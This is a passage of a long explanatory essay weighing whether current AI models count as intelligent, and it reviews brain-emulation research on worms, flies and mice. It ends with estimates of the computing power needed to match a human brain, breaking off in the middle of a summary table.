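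Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, calls the size of the table "beside the point" in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He is right if the point is to define intelligence. Suppose someone defined a forgery as a painting that experts can tell from the original. A perfect forgery would still be a forgery, so it would refute the definition even if no painter could produce one. Similarly, if intelligence were just giving good answers, Block's machine would be intelligent, and that conclusion is hard to accept even though nobody can build the machine.

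Size matters when people judge real machines, because no table could be big enough to hold every possible long conversation. A machine that copes with long, unpredictable conversations must therefore work out its answers by some far more compact method. Good conversation is thus evidence of real processing, though not of any particular kind. Maudlin says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. But this assumes that the models are unintelligent, and Block's example can't establish that, because the models don't look up whole conversations.

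### The case that current models are intelligent

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current language models have general intelligence. They start from a common definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They say this takes breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They set no exact threshold, but treat humans as clearly having general intelligence and pocket calculators as clearly lacking it.

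Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes their three levels of evidence:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation |
| Expert | Gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs |

Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had already reached the expert level. They don't require the superhuman level, since few people reach it. Chen told Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". This standard is lower than the definition they start from, because a system could match one well-educated person and still fail at many tasks that people in general can do. Their conclusion could therefore be true even if advanced AI did not yet exist.

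Chen and colleagues reject the objection that intelligence requires a body. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, points out that Hawking did have a body. He thinks the serious form of the objection is that a general intelligence has to respond to feedback from its surroundings. This is partly a claim about how systems acquire abilities, which engineers can test by training systems with and without such feedback.

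Chen and colleagues also write that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) objects that in an open-ended situation nobody has specified the task, so a general intelligence has to work out for itself what is worth doing. This objection is partly about ability, since a manager who has to make a shop profitable must discover what needs fixing, and a machine that couldn't do that would fail at the job. But the machine need not choose the overall goal, since employees often do excellent work towards goals their employers chose.

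Some critics say that language models lack a model of the world. Chen and colleagues answer that having one requires only being able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Ali Hasan notes on Daily Nous that this conflicts with Searle's argument, which Chen and colleagues don't address in their answer. With a good enough rulebook, the man in Searle's room could answer questions about what would have happened if the hamburger had been fine, without knowing he was doing so.

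### Whether it matters how a machine gets its answers

Chen and colleagues say that people infer one another's intelligence from behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head, and should judge machines the same way. Maudlin replies that people judging one another already know an important fact, that a human brain produced the behaviour. Shoppers can recognise fruit at a glance, he says, but would need to look harder if they knew someone had been making convincing fakes.

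Suppose that real pears always look real and that nine in ten wax pears do too. In a shop where one pear in a thousand is wax, a pear that looks real is real 99.9% of the time. In a theatre's props room where half the pears are wax, the figure is 53%. The same evidence therefore justifies much less confidence in the props room.

Maudlin is right that the origin of an answer is relevant evidence. How much it should count depends on how likely engineered systems were to be intelligent in the first place, which is what the two sides disagree about. Maudlin wants to know whether a machine works in a suitably similar way to people, but he admits that nobody understands how human intelligence works. His point also matters only to someone asking whether the machine is intelligent, and not to someone who just needs it to do a task.

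In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that only the human mind is a "black box". Nobody fully knows how people produce intelligent behaviour, so intelligence is the best available explanation for it. Engineers do know that language models work by statistical optimisation of word prediction, and Vannacci thinks this explains the models' behaviour without any need for intelligence. He doesn't claim that AGI is impossible in principle, but he would want evidence that the known mechanism can't fully account for what a system does.

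No physical machine could meet this standard, because its mechanism always accounts for what it does. If the brain is wholly physical, a person couldn't meet it either once neuroscience was complete. But a full explanation of how people work wouldn't make them any less intelligent. Explanations at different levels can also both be true. A calculator's transistors fully account for the digits on its display, but it also displayed 12 because it added 7 and 5.

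"Word prediction" also describes what a model was trained to do better than how it does it. One contributor to Leiter Reports cites research suggesting that models plan before they write. Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, answers that a system can be too complex to trace step by step without being mysterious in principle. That is true, but we can know that a mechanism isn't mysterious without knowing whether it amounts to intelligence.

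### Imitation and the real thing

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects to defining intelligence as the ability to do "cognitive" tasks. If those are the tasks that require intelligence, he says, the definition is circular. He also thinks it is too broad. A miner who defines gold as yellow metal can't use that definition to prove he has found gold, because pyrite fits it as well. In his view, mathematics and language are only effects of intelligence, which consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another.

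Anyone defining intelligence should take these objections seriously, but they matter much less for a definition of advanced AI, which can list the tasks the AI must be able to do. "Translate this contract" and "find the tumour in this scan" are clear enough instructions even if nobody agrees on what intelligence is.

Feser also compares AI to stage magic. Penn and Teller may invent ever more convincing tricks, but we know they aren't doing real magic, because their methods could only imitate it. He says computers likewise respond only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning. The letters "love" usually go with the concept of love, so a program that tracks the letters can often produce the right sentence. More data may improve the imitation, but it won't give the machine any grasp of the concept.

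The comparison with a magic trick applies much better to understanding than to performance. A magician only appears to saw an assistant in half, but a program that translates a contract produces a real translation, which both parties can sign and a court can enforce. One reader of Feser's blog asks whether Feser thinks there is any specific behaviour that computers will never manage. That is the right question about advanced AI, but Feser's argument about symbols and meaning doesn't settle it, because the imitation could keep improving even if the argument is correct.

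### Disagreements that tests could settle

Some of the replies to Chen and colleagues mix claims about understanding with claims about ability. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which expands on their letter to *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that the same behaviour can come from quite different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, even among photographs they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say this didn't show any flexible reasoning beyond the task the pigeons had learned.

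Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models usually answered confidently. They take this as a sign of different underlying processes, and they may well be right. It is also a difference in performance, because someone who relies on a rating needs to know how much to trust it. Better-calibrated models would remove that difference whether or not they understood the news.

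For example, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter says that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges, because they learn from written opinions, which sometimes leave out the judges' political or practical reasons. Another contributor to his blog replies that engineers could train a model to take such reasons into account. If Leiter is right, models will predict some rulings badly, and lawyers can check whether they do.

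If someone agrees that a machine gives the right answer in every case, however strange, but still says that it doesn't understand, their claim is no longer about what the machine can do.

### Consciousness and living things

Much of the resistance to calling machines intelligent comes from the idea that a real mind has experiences. Searle linked understanding closely to consciousness in his later work, and he thought both depend on the biology of the brain. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who holds a related view, emphasises that brains evolved to keep bodies alive by predicting and regulating things like heartbeat and blood chemistry, and he suspects that experience grows out of this. Others with biological views, including Bishop and Nasuto, place more weight on how living things maintain themselves.

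Supporters of machine consciousness often cite a thought experiment in which engineers replace a person's neurons one by one with artificial devices. If experience required living cells, it would have to fade or vanish during the replacement while the person kept reporting vivid colours, which seems hard to believe. Someone who shares Seth's view can reply that no device could reproduce everything a neuron does. But a person with slightly different neurons might do the same work equally well, so even this reply doesn't establish a limit on what machines can do.

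*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts 14 objections to digital consciousness into three levels. Only three objections concern inputs and outputs, such as the claim that consciousness requires an ability no program can have. If one of those is right, there is something digital computers cannot do, at least in practice. Four others concern the steps a system goes through, and seven, including the biological views, concern its physical make-up. A machine could fail to be conscious for any of those eleven reasons and still produce all the right outputs, though some of them, such as a need for analog processing, might also make a digital machine slower or more expensive.

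Consciousness matters a great deal for moral status, meaning whether a being's interests count for their own sake. If a machine that keeps a company's accounts can suffer, its owners may be wronging it, but if it has no experiences, most people would say it has no welfare to harm, however good it is at accounting.

In early 2025, *Futures with Digital Minds* surveyed 67 people, including AI researchers, philosophers, forecasters and specialists in digital minds, about computers with subjective experience. The median probability that such computers are possible in principle was 90%, and the most common answer was 100%. Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, who ran the survey, warn that people who take digital minds seriously were probably more likely to take part. The median probability of a digital mind by 2040 was about 50% among AI researchers and digital minds specialists, but 15% among the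 seven professional forecasters.

The participants' median estimate was a 27.5% chance that the first digital mind would arrive before AGI, which the survey defined as a system that matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. This partly reflects how soon many of them expected AGI. It also means that most of them could imagine a machine that does nearly all human work without experiencing anything.

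## Attempts to copy brains and parts of brains

The argument from the brain assumes that something other than living tissue could do what neurons do. Researchers have tested this on a small scale, with computer models of whole nervous systems and with devices that stand in for parts of them. Their results are also relevant to Chalmers's emulation argument, which assumes that people will one day be able to model a whole human brain.

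### What an emulation needs

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain by any means, while an emulation produces them by going through the same internal causes and effects, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary could write convincing new entries, but if asked about a childhood holiday that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would remember the holiday or report having forgotten it.

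An emulation needs a wiring diagram, or connectome, that shows which neurons connect to each other and through how many synapses. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope, and trace each fibre from one slice to the next. Software now does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

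The modeller also has to know how easily each neuron fires, how strongly each synapse acts, and whether that synapse excites or inhibits. Electron microscope images show little of this. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* that two synapses can look alike but behave differently.

Finally, the modeller needs recordings from living brains to set the unknown values and check the finished model. As of 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings covered about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and about half of a worm's neurons, and were usually too slow to pick out individual firings.

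### The worm with 302 neurons

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, but nobody has emulated the worm in the forty years since. They worked on the diagram for about 15 years, spending much of that time tracing neurons across printed photographs with coloured pens. They found roughly 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells.

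OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that can crawl. The most detailed attempt, BAAIWorm (2024), connects model neurons, which have 14 types of ion channel, to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The body zigzags towards food much as a real worm does. But *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) notes that BAAIWorm includes only 136 of the worm's neurons, so it models one kind of behaviour rather than the whole nervous system. BAAIWorm's developers also adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings, and they checked their models of single neurons against electrical measurements from only five cells.

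The existing map of the worm's brain isn't enough to reproduce it, because the map leaves out a great deal. Sceptics sometimes cite the worm as proof that even a complete map of a brain isn't enough. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched how the others responded. Across 23,433 pairs of neurons, the signals differed from what models based on the anatomy predicted. Experiments with mutant worms showed that part of the difference came from chemicals that travel outside the synapses, which wiring diagrams don't include.

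The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, which are small signalling molecules, and biologists have matched peptides to receptors in 461 pairs. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that includes neuropeptides. Modellers also don't know the electrical properties of most of the worm's neurons, many of which signal by gradual changes in voltage instead of firing. Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, so combining data from different animals, as the 1986 diagram did with five, adds errors.

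Some of the reasons are more mundane. The worm bends constantly, which makes its neurons hard to track. Laboratories have also collected data for their own purposes and in their own formats. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

### What the fruit fly's wiring predicts

In 2024 a large collaboration called FlyWire published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, estimates that correcting the first version took 33 person-years.

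Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the diagram into a working model of 127,400 neurons in about the simplest way possible. Every neuron follows the same equation:

*T* · d*v*/d*t* = *g* − (*v* − *V*_rest)

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *V*_rest is its resting value of −52 millivolts, *T* is 20 milliseconds, and *g* is the input from other neurons. A signal from an excitatory synapse raises *g* by 0.275 millivolts, and one from an inhibitory synapse lowers it by the same amount. Either change fades within a few milliseconds. Without input, the voltage leaks back to its resting value. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. With these numbers, about 160 excitatory synapses would have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire. Shiu and colleagues took all the values from earlier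 work except the 0.275, the only one they were free to choose.

Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made the neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) fire, as it does in a real fly. When the connection strengths were shuffled at random, this happened in only one of 100 simulations. The model also predicted that only one of two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae would strongly activate a neuron that triggers grooming, although both groups connect to it directly, that one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Experiments on living flies confirmed the prediction.

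Shiu and colleagues could test 164 of their model's predictions, and 91% were right. But 106 of those predictions came from a single experiment on which types of neuron make a fly extend its proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would, and 10 of them did. It missed four others, so it was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. This may be the source of the 95% accuracy that Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reported for the fly's motor behaviour. Guessing "no" every time would have scored 87%, so it is more impressive that the model found 10 of the 14 types with one false alarm. On the remaining predictions, the model was right 84% of the time.

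The model was wrong about some neurons that work by inhibition. Its neurons are silent until something activates them, so inhibiting them has no effect. It was also wrong about a neuron that seems to rely on neuropeptides.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tried to work out the missing properties instead of giving every neuron the same ones. They built a model of 45,669 neurons in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They took its wiring from earlier maps, then trained it to detect motion in video clips by adjusting only 734 unknown values, such as how quickly each type of cell responds. They used no recordings of neural activity in training, but the model's activity agreed with measurements from 26 studies. Taken together, the ten best of their 50 trained versions correctly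 predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to light or to dark.

With the fly's wiring but random values in place of the trained ones, the model still predicted cells' preferences for light or dark well, but it predicted poorly which cells respond to which direction of motion. The 50 trained versions also differed from one another. In some, a certain cell type responded to upward motion, as it does in the fly. In others it responded to downward motion, and those versions did the task almost as well. Measuring that cell type in a real fly was enough to rule out the wrong versions and settle how two other types behave.

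### Flies with simulated bodies

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems showed a video of a simulated fly that walks to food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called the simulation the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* repeated the claim, and Futurism reported that the company wanted to emulate a mouse next and eventually a human.

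Eon Systems claims much less in its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team, which includes Shiu, combined his brain model with an existing simulated body. A few of the model's neurons control the fly's direction and speed, while separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons affects the body. The fly also has a visual system, but Eon Systems calls its activity "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does. The company warns against taking the result as proof that wiring alone is enough to reproduce a fly's behaviour.

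Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed why realistic movement is weak evidence that a brain has been copied accurately. They connected the worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body, fed signals from the legs into the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained an artificial network to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. Worms have no legs, so the walking can't have come from anything the worm's wiring does in nature. The trained network had learned to produce walking from whatever activity it received, and Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's.

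More demonstrations followed later in the year, when researchers released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that the map contains over 166,000 neurons and that software engineers soon had it running the video game Doom. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of one, in which a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, said it had been trained on a single song and could not play others.

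The best test so far used no training at all. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, started from a map of a female fly that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. They gave its 172,433 neurons the same standard values that Shiu and colleagues had used and put the network in a simulated body. The fly then had to find 32 sources of odour in nine arenas with walls in the way. They ran the same test with several altered versions:

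| Version | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Each neuron's partners shuffled | 18% |
| Mushroom body (a learning centre) disabled | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| Same leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

The shuffled network kept the number of connections each neuron had and whether they excited or inhibited, so the difference between 95% and 18% must come from which neurons connect to which. Eon's video lacked this comparison. The result still depends partly on hand-written rules. One rule makes the simulated fly turn according to the output of the mushroom body, but in a real fly that output passes through other neurons before it reaches the legs.

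Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and seven passed every check. Several of the failures had clear causes. For instance, a neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump failed to activate the motor neuron for the jump, because in a real fly the two communicate mainly through gap junctions, which the map leaves out. When the researchers added a connection by hand to replace the gap junctions, the pathway worked.

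### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

Mammal brains are much further from emulation. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) maps a cubic millimetre of one mouse's brain, about 0.2% of the whole. Before mapping it, the team recorded about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. The piece contains roughly 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a fly's whole brain, and software detected 523 million synapses in it, about ten times as many as the fly has. People have checked only a small fraction of the neurons.

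The map provides data for models but is not a working copy. Many of its fibres come from neurons outside the piece, so anyone building a model would have to guess what signals they carry. Kording and colleagues add that most datasets of this kind lack molecular detail or do not show how the cells respond to interference. Researchers have mapped a similar volume of human cortex, less than a millionth of the brain. As of 2025, they had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in that sample.

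### Devices that replace neural parts

Engineers have had more success copying parts of the nervous system that have a narrow function. A cochlear implant splits sound into frequency bands and sends each band to a different electrode in the inner ear, with high pitches at one end and low pitches at the other. Most implants have between 12 and 22 electrodes, while the auditory nerve has around 30,000 fibres. Even so, in a 2020 review, Isabelle Boisvert and colleagues found that adults' average score on recognising single words in quiet rose from 8.2% before the implant to 53.9% afterwards.

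A cochlear implant sends a crude version of the signals from the hair cells it replaces, without copying the cells themselves, and over several months the brain learns to use it. This is good evidence that neurons can work with artificial parts, and that replacements need not be exact. But the implant does only the first step of hearing, and living neurons still do the later steps, such as recognising words.

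A memory prosthesis developed by Theodore Berger, Robert Hampson and colleagues comes closer to replacing a step in thinking. The hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories, contains a region called CA3 that sends signals to another called CA1. In a 2011 experiment, rats had to remember which of two levers they had pressed and then press the other one. The researchers recorded both regions and fitted a model that predicted CA1's firing from CA3's. They used a drug to disrupt the signals between neurons, which made the rats worse at the task. When electrodes stimulated CA1 with the model's patterns for correct memories, the rats' performance recovered.

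In 2018 the group tried a similar method on people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. The patients saw a picture and later had to pick it out from several others. Stimulation based on each patient's own patterns of neural activity improved short-term memory by 37% and recognition in a later test by 35%. These effects are large, but the study had few patients. Their hippocampus was also still working, so the device helped it rather than replaced it. The experiment on rats is better evidence that a model can take over a neural function, though only for a choice between two levers.

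### A deep network fitted to one neuron

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London studied how complex an artificial neural network must be to imitate a single neuron. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), they fed random signals to the synapses of a detailed computer model of a large neuron from the rat's cortex, and trained artificial networks to predict the model's output to the nearest millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to predict it accurately, and they also did well on inputs quite unlike those they were trained on.

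Most of the difficulty in copying the model neuron came from its NMDA receptors, whose response to a signal depends on the voltage of the nearby membrane. With these receptors removed, a network with a single hidden layer was enough to copy the neuron.

A neuron is far more complicated than the units in AI systems, and people often cite this study to show it. But the number of layers needed to match a neuron depends on the kind of network as well as on the neuron. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same data with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, using a unit with several internal memories that fade at different speeds.

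The artificial network was fitted to a computer model of a neuron, so the study can't be evidence that a computer can do whatever a real neuron does, though it is sometimes taken that way. If real neurons did something that no program could, the detailed model would have left it out, and the artificial network would have fitted the model just as well.

### Missing data or a missing principle

These results show that some neural functions, including the first step of hearing and a simple memory signal, can work outside living tissue. The fly models support a weaker claim, that programs can predict what some circuits do, since correctly predicting feeding is not the same as building a device that controls feeding in a fly. The results fall far short of showing that everything a human brain does would also work outside living tissue. Researchers started with functions that have clear inputs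 and outputs, and planning a career or understanding a joke may be much harder to separate from the rest of the brain.

The failure to copy the worm's nervous system is the best evidence on the other side, because the worm is so small and people have worked on it for so long. One possible explanation is that researchers know roughly what matters but haven't measured enough of it. Another is that neurons do something that no existing model represents, in which case more measurements of the usual kind wouldn't help.

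Missing data seems more likely to me. When researchers have found the source of a model's mistake, it has generally been something biologists already knew about, such as a gap junction or a neuropeptide. This isn't conclusive, since an unknown mechanism would be harder to trace. Some evidence also suggests that more data helps. Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the worms' future neural activity, and the errors of one type of network shrank steadily as the data grew. They could predict only about 20 seconds ahead at best, and estimated that predicting several times further ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

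An experiment on the worm could distinguish the two explanations. Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed the main part of it in 2023: activate or silence every neuron, alone and in combination, and work out how each one responds to its inputs. Kording and colleagues would add maps of the molecules at each synapse, matched to measurements of how the same synapses behave. The full test would go like this:

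1. Measure the neurons, synapses, gap junctions and neuropeptides in as many worms as necessary.
2. Build a model from these parts, without adjusting it to reproduce the behaviour of the whole worm.
3. Before looking at the results, predict what worms will do when experimenters silence combinations of neurons that they have not silenced before, or put the worms in unfamiliar surroundings.
4. Compare the errors with the differences between one real worm and another.
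5. Repeat with more complete measurements each time.

If more complete measurements kept shrinking the errors until the model differed from a worm no more than worms differ from each other, the problem was missing data. If the model predicted each part accurately but still failed to predict the whole worm, however complete the measurements, the theory would be missing something. The third step matters because a model with enough training can reproduce familiar behaviour through the wrong mechanism, as the worm that walked like a fly shows.

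Kording and colleagues suggest trying their approach on the retina first, because experimenters can control exactly what light enters it and record the signals that come out. They accept that the approach fails if it does not work even there.

A lasting failure would not show that neurons do something uncomputable. The missing principle might be an ordinary physical process that programs could include once someone discovered it, as they can already include gap junctions. To support Penrose's view, researchers would have to find the process and show that no program could approximate it well enough to reproduce what the worm does.

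## Whether physics allows enough computation

Even if every process in a neuron is computable, a computer that did the brain's work might have to be larger than anything people could build or power. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues doesn't settle this, because it concerns how fast the required computation grows, not how large it is for a human brain. Published estimates of the computing speed needed to match the brain range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s (arithmetic operations a second), according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. A good phone can reach the lowest estimate, while all the world's computers together fall far short of the highest.

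The fullest treatment is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and estimated what computing speed would be enough for any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. A shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge anyone has seen is made of steel. A builder might calculate that 100,000 bricks are enough to do the job of the steel, but a better design could need far fewer. Carlsmith's figures are likewise amounts that would probably be enough, not minimums, and they don't assume that the brain does arithmetic.

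### Modelling the signals between neurons

Carlsmith puts most weight on estimating the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms. A process inside a cell can affect how well someone does a task only if it affects the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduced those signals could therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. Multiplying these gives 10^13 to 10^15 pulses arriving at synapses each second. Simple models use about one operation to calculate the effect of each pulse, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. The total is between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. The higher firing rates that some researchers report, up to about four a second, would raise the top of the range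 only to 4 × 10^17.

The model also has to calculate when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for this, which again comes to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. The equation that Shiu and colleagues used for every neuron in their fly model fits within this allowance. Updating it 10,000 times a second, at about ten operations per update, would take 10^5 FLOP/s per neuron.

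Brains also learn, and they use many signals besides pulses, such as the neuropeptides missing from simulations of the worm. Carlsmith claims that these processes add little to the total computation, even if they are important. Most of them act slowly or over a wide area, so a program could update them much less often than it updates a neuron's voltage. This argument seems reasonable for known mechanisms, but it can't cover undiscovered ones.

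The estimate could be much too low if single neurons are harder to imitate than it assumes. The deep network that Beniaguev and colleagues fitted to one cortical neuron would imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. But Spieler and colleagues later matched the same data with a much smaller model, which has roughly 10,000 adjustable numbers. If a computer used each number once a millisecond, at two operations a time, 86 billion such neurons would need about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, several hundred times less. Even this is probably too high, since most of the brain's neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with only a few inputs each.

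Another later analysis, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, starts from Carlsmith's estimate and lowers it modestly. It also treats memory as a separate requirement, which Carlsmith had mostly set aside.

### Scaling up from one part of the brain

Another method is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scale up. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina, the layer of neural tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that detecting edges and motion as the retina does takes about 10^9 calculations a second. The whole brain is between 1,000 and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, energy use, neurons or synapses. That gives an estimate of 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the brain.

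But the retina does more than detect edges and motion. For example, it adapts to changes in light and can anticipate where a moving object will be. Neural networks that predict the retina's actual output seem to need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. This estimate for the retina is at least 10,000 times Moravec's, mostly because the two rest on different assumptions about what the retina does. Either estimate could be wrong, since Moravec left out some of the retina's functions and the networks may use more computation than necessary.

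Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computation from the visual cortex, using an image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2, which takes about 10^9 operations to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the network would need 10^10 FLOP/s to keep up. The network isn't as good as a person, so suppose human-level recognition would take 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s. Suppose too that this kind of recognition occupies 1% of the visual cortex, which has between 1% and 10% of the brain's neurons. Recognition would then use 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and the whole brain would need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

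Carlsmith calls these assumptions "very made-up", and other choices gave results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. Eric Drexler made several comparisons between AI systems and parts of the brain and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic capacity. All such comparisons depend on the rest of the brain being about as hard to imitate as the parts engineers have already imitated, but engineers may have imitated those parts first because they are easier.

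### Comparing communication

Much of the work in both computers and brains is moving information around. Paul Christiano, then a technical adviser to the foundation that published Carlsmith's report, loosely estimated that the brain moves information no better than a V100, a chip from 2017 that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. If the trade-offs between moving information and processing it are similar in brains and chips, 10^14 FLOP/s might be enough to match the brain.

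AI Impacts got a higher figure from a standard test of how quickly computers can follow links through a large random network. If each pulse that crosses a synapse counts as following one link, the brain would follow between 2 × 10^13 and 6 × 10^14 links a second. Eight leading supercomputers had roughly 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link they could follow in a second, and the same ratio would give the brain 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This is weak evidence, because the ratio depends on what buyers wanted the supercomputers to do. Carlsmith reported both estimates without checking them.

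### Landauer's limit

Carlsmith's remaining method starts from how much power the brain uses. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, whatever the machine is made of. For example, a memory could be one molecule in a box with a partition down the middle, with the molecule on the left for 0 and on the right for 1. Erasing the memory means putting the molecule on the left, whichever side it started on.

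1. Before the erasure the molecule could be on either side, and afterwards it can be on only one. Halving the number of possible states lowers the memory's entropy by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin.
2. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much.
3. Surroundings at temperature *T* gain entropy *Q*/*T* when they absorb heat *Q*.
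4. The erasure must therefore release heat of at least

*Q* = *kT* ln 2

Body temperature is about 310 kelvins, so the minimum is

1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules

The brain uses 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. Erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. If a chip adds 7 and 5 and keeps only the 12, the original numbers can't be recovered, because 8 and 4 give the same sum. If each operation erased just one bit, a computer at body temperature could do at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s on 20 watts. Erasing eight bits per operation would lower the maximum to about 10^21 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith estimates a maximum of about 10^19 FLOP/s for the way present chips multiply.

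None of these figures is an upper limit on the FLOP/s needed to match a brain, because the brain may do things that erase few bits but take many operations to imitate. The soap bubble that worried Topper settles into its shape without erasing any bits, while a computer normally erases many to calculate that shape. A computer can also avoid erasing bits. If it replaces 7 and 5 with 7 and 12, it can recover the 5 by subtracting, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be made reversible in this way, given some extra time and memory. A computer can also use more power than the brain's 20 watts.

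The number of pulses reaching synapses gives a better reason to doubt that the brain needs anything like 10^21 FLOP/s. On Carlsmith's figures, that number is at most 10^15 per second. If the brain's 20 watts were shared equally among them, each pulse would get at least 2 × 10^−14 joules, about seven million times Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit. For the total to exceed 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, imitating the effect of each pulse would have to take more than seven million operations. Carlsmith found arguments of this kind more persuasive than Landauer's limit itself.

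The four methods give these ranges:

| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Modelling the mechanisms | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Scaling up from the retina | 10^12 to 10^20 |
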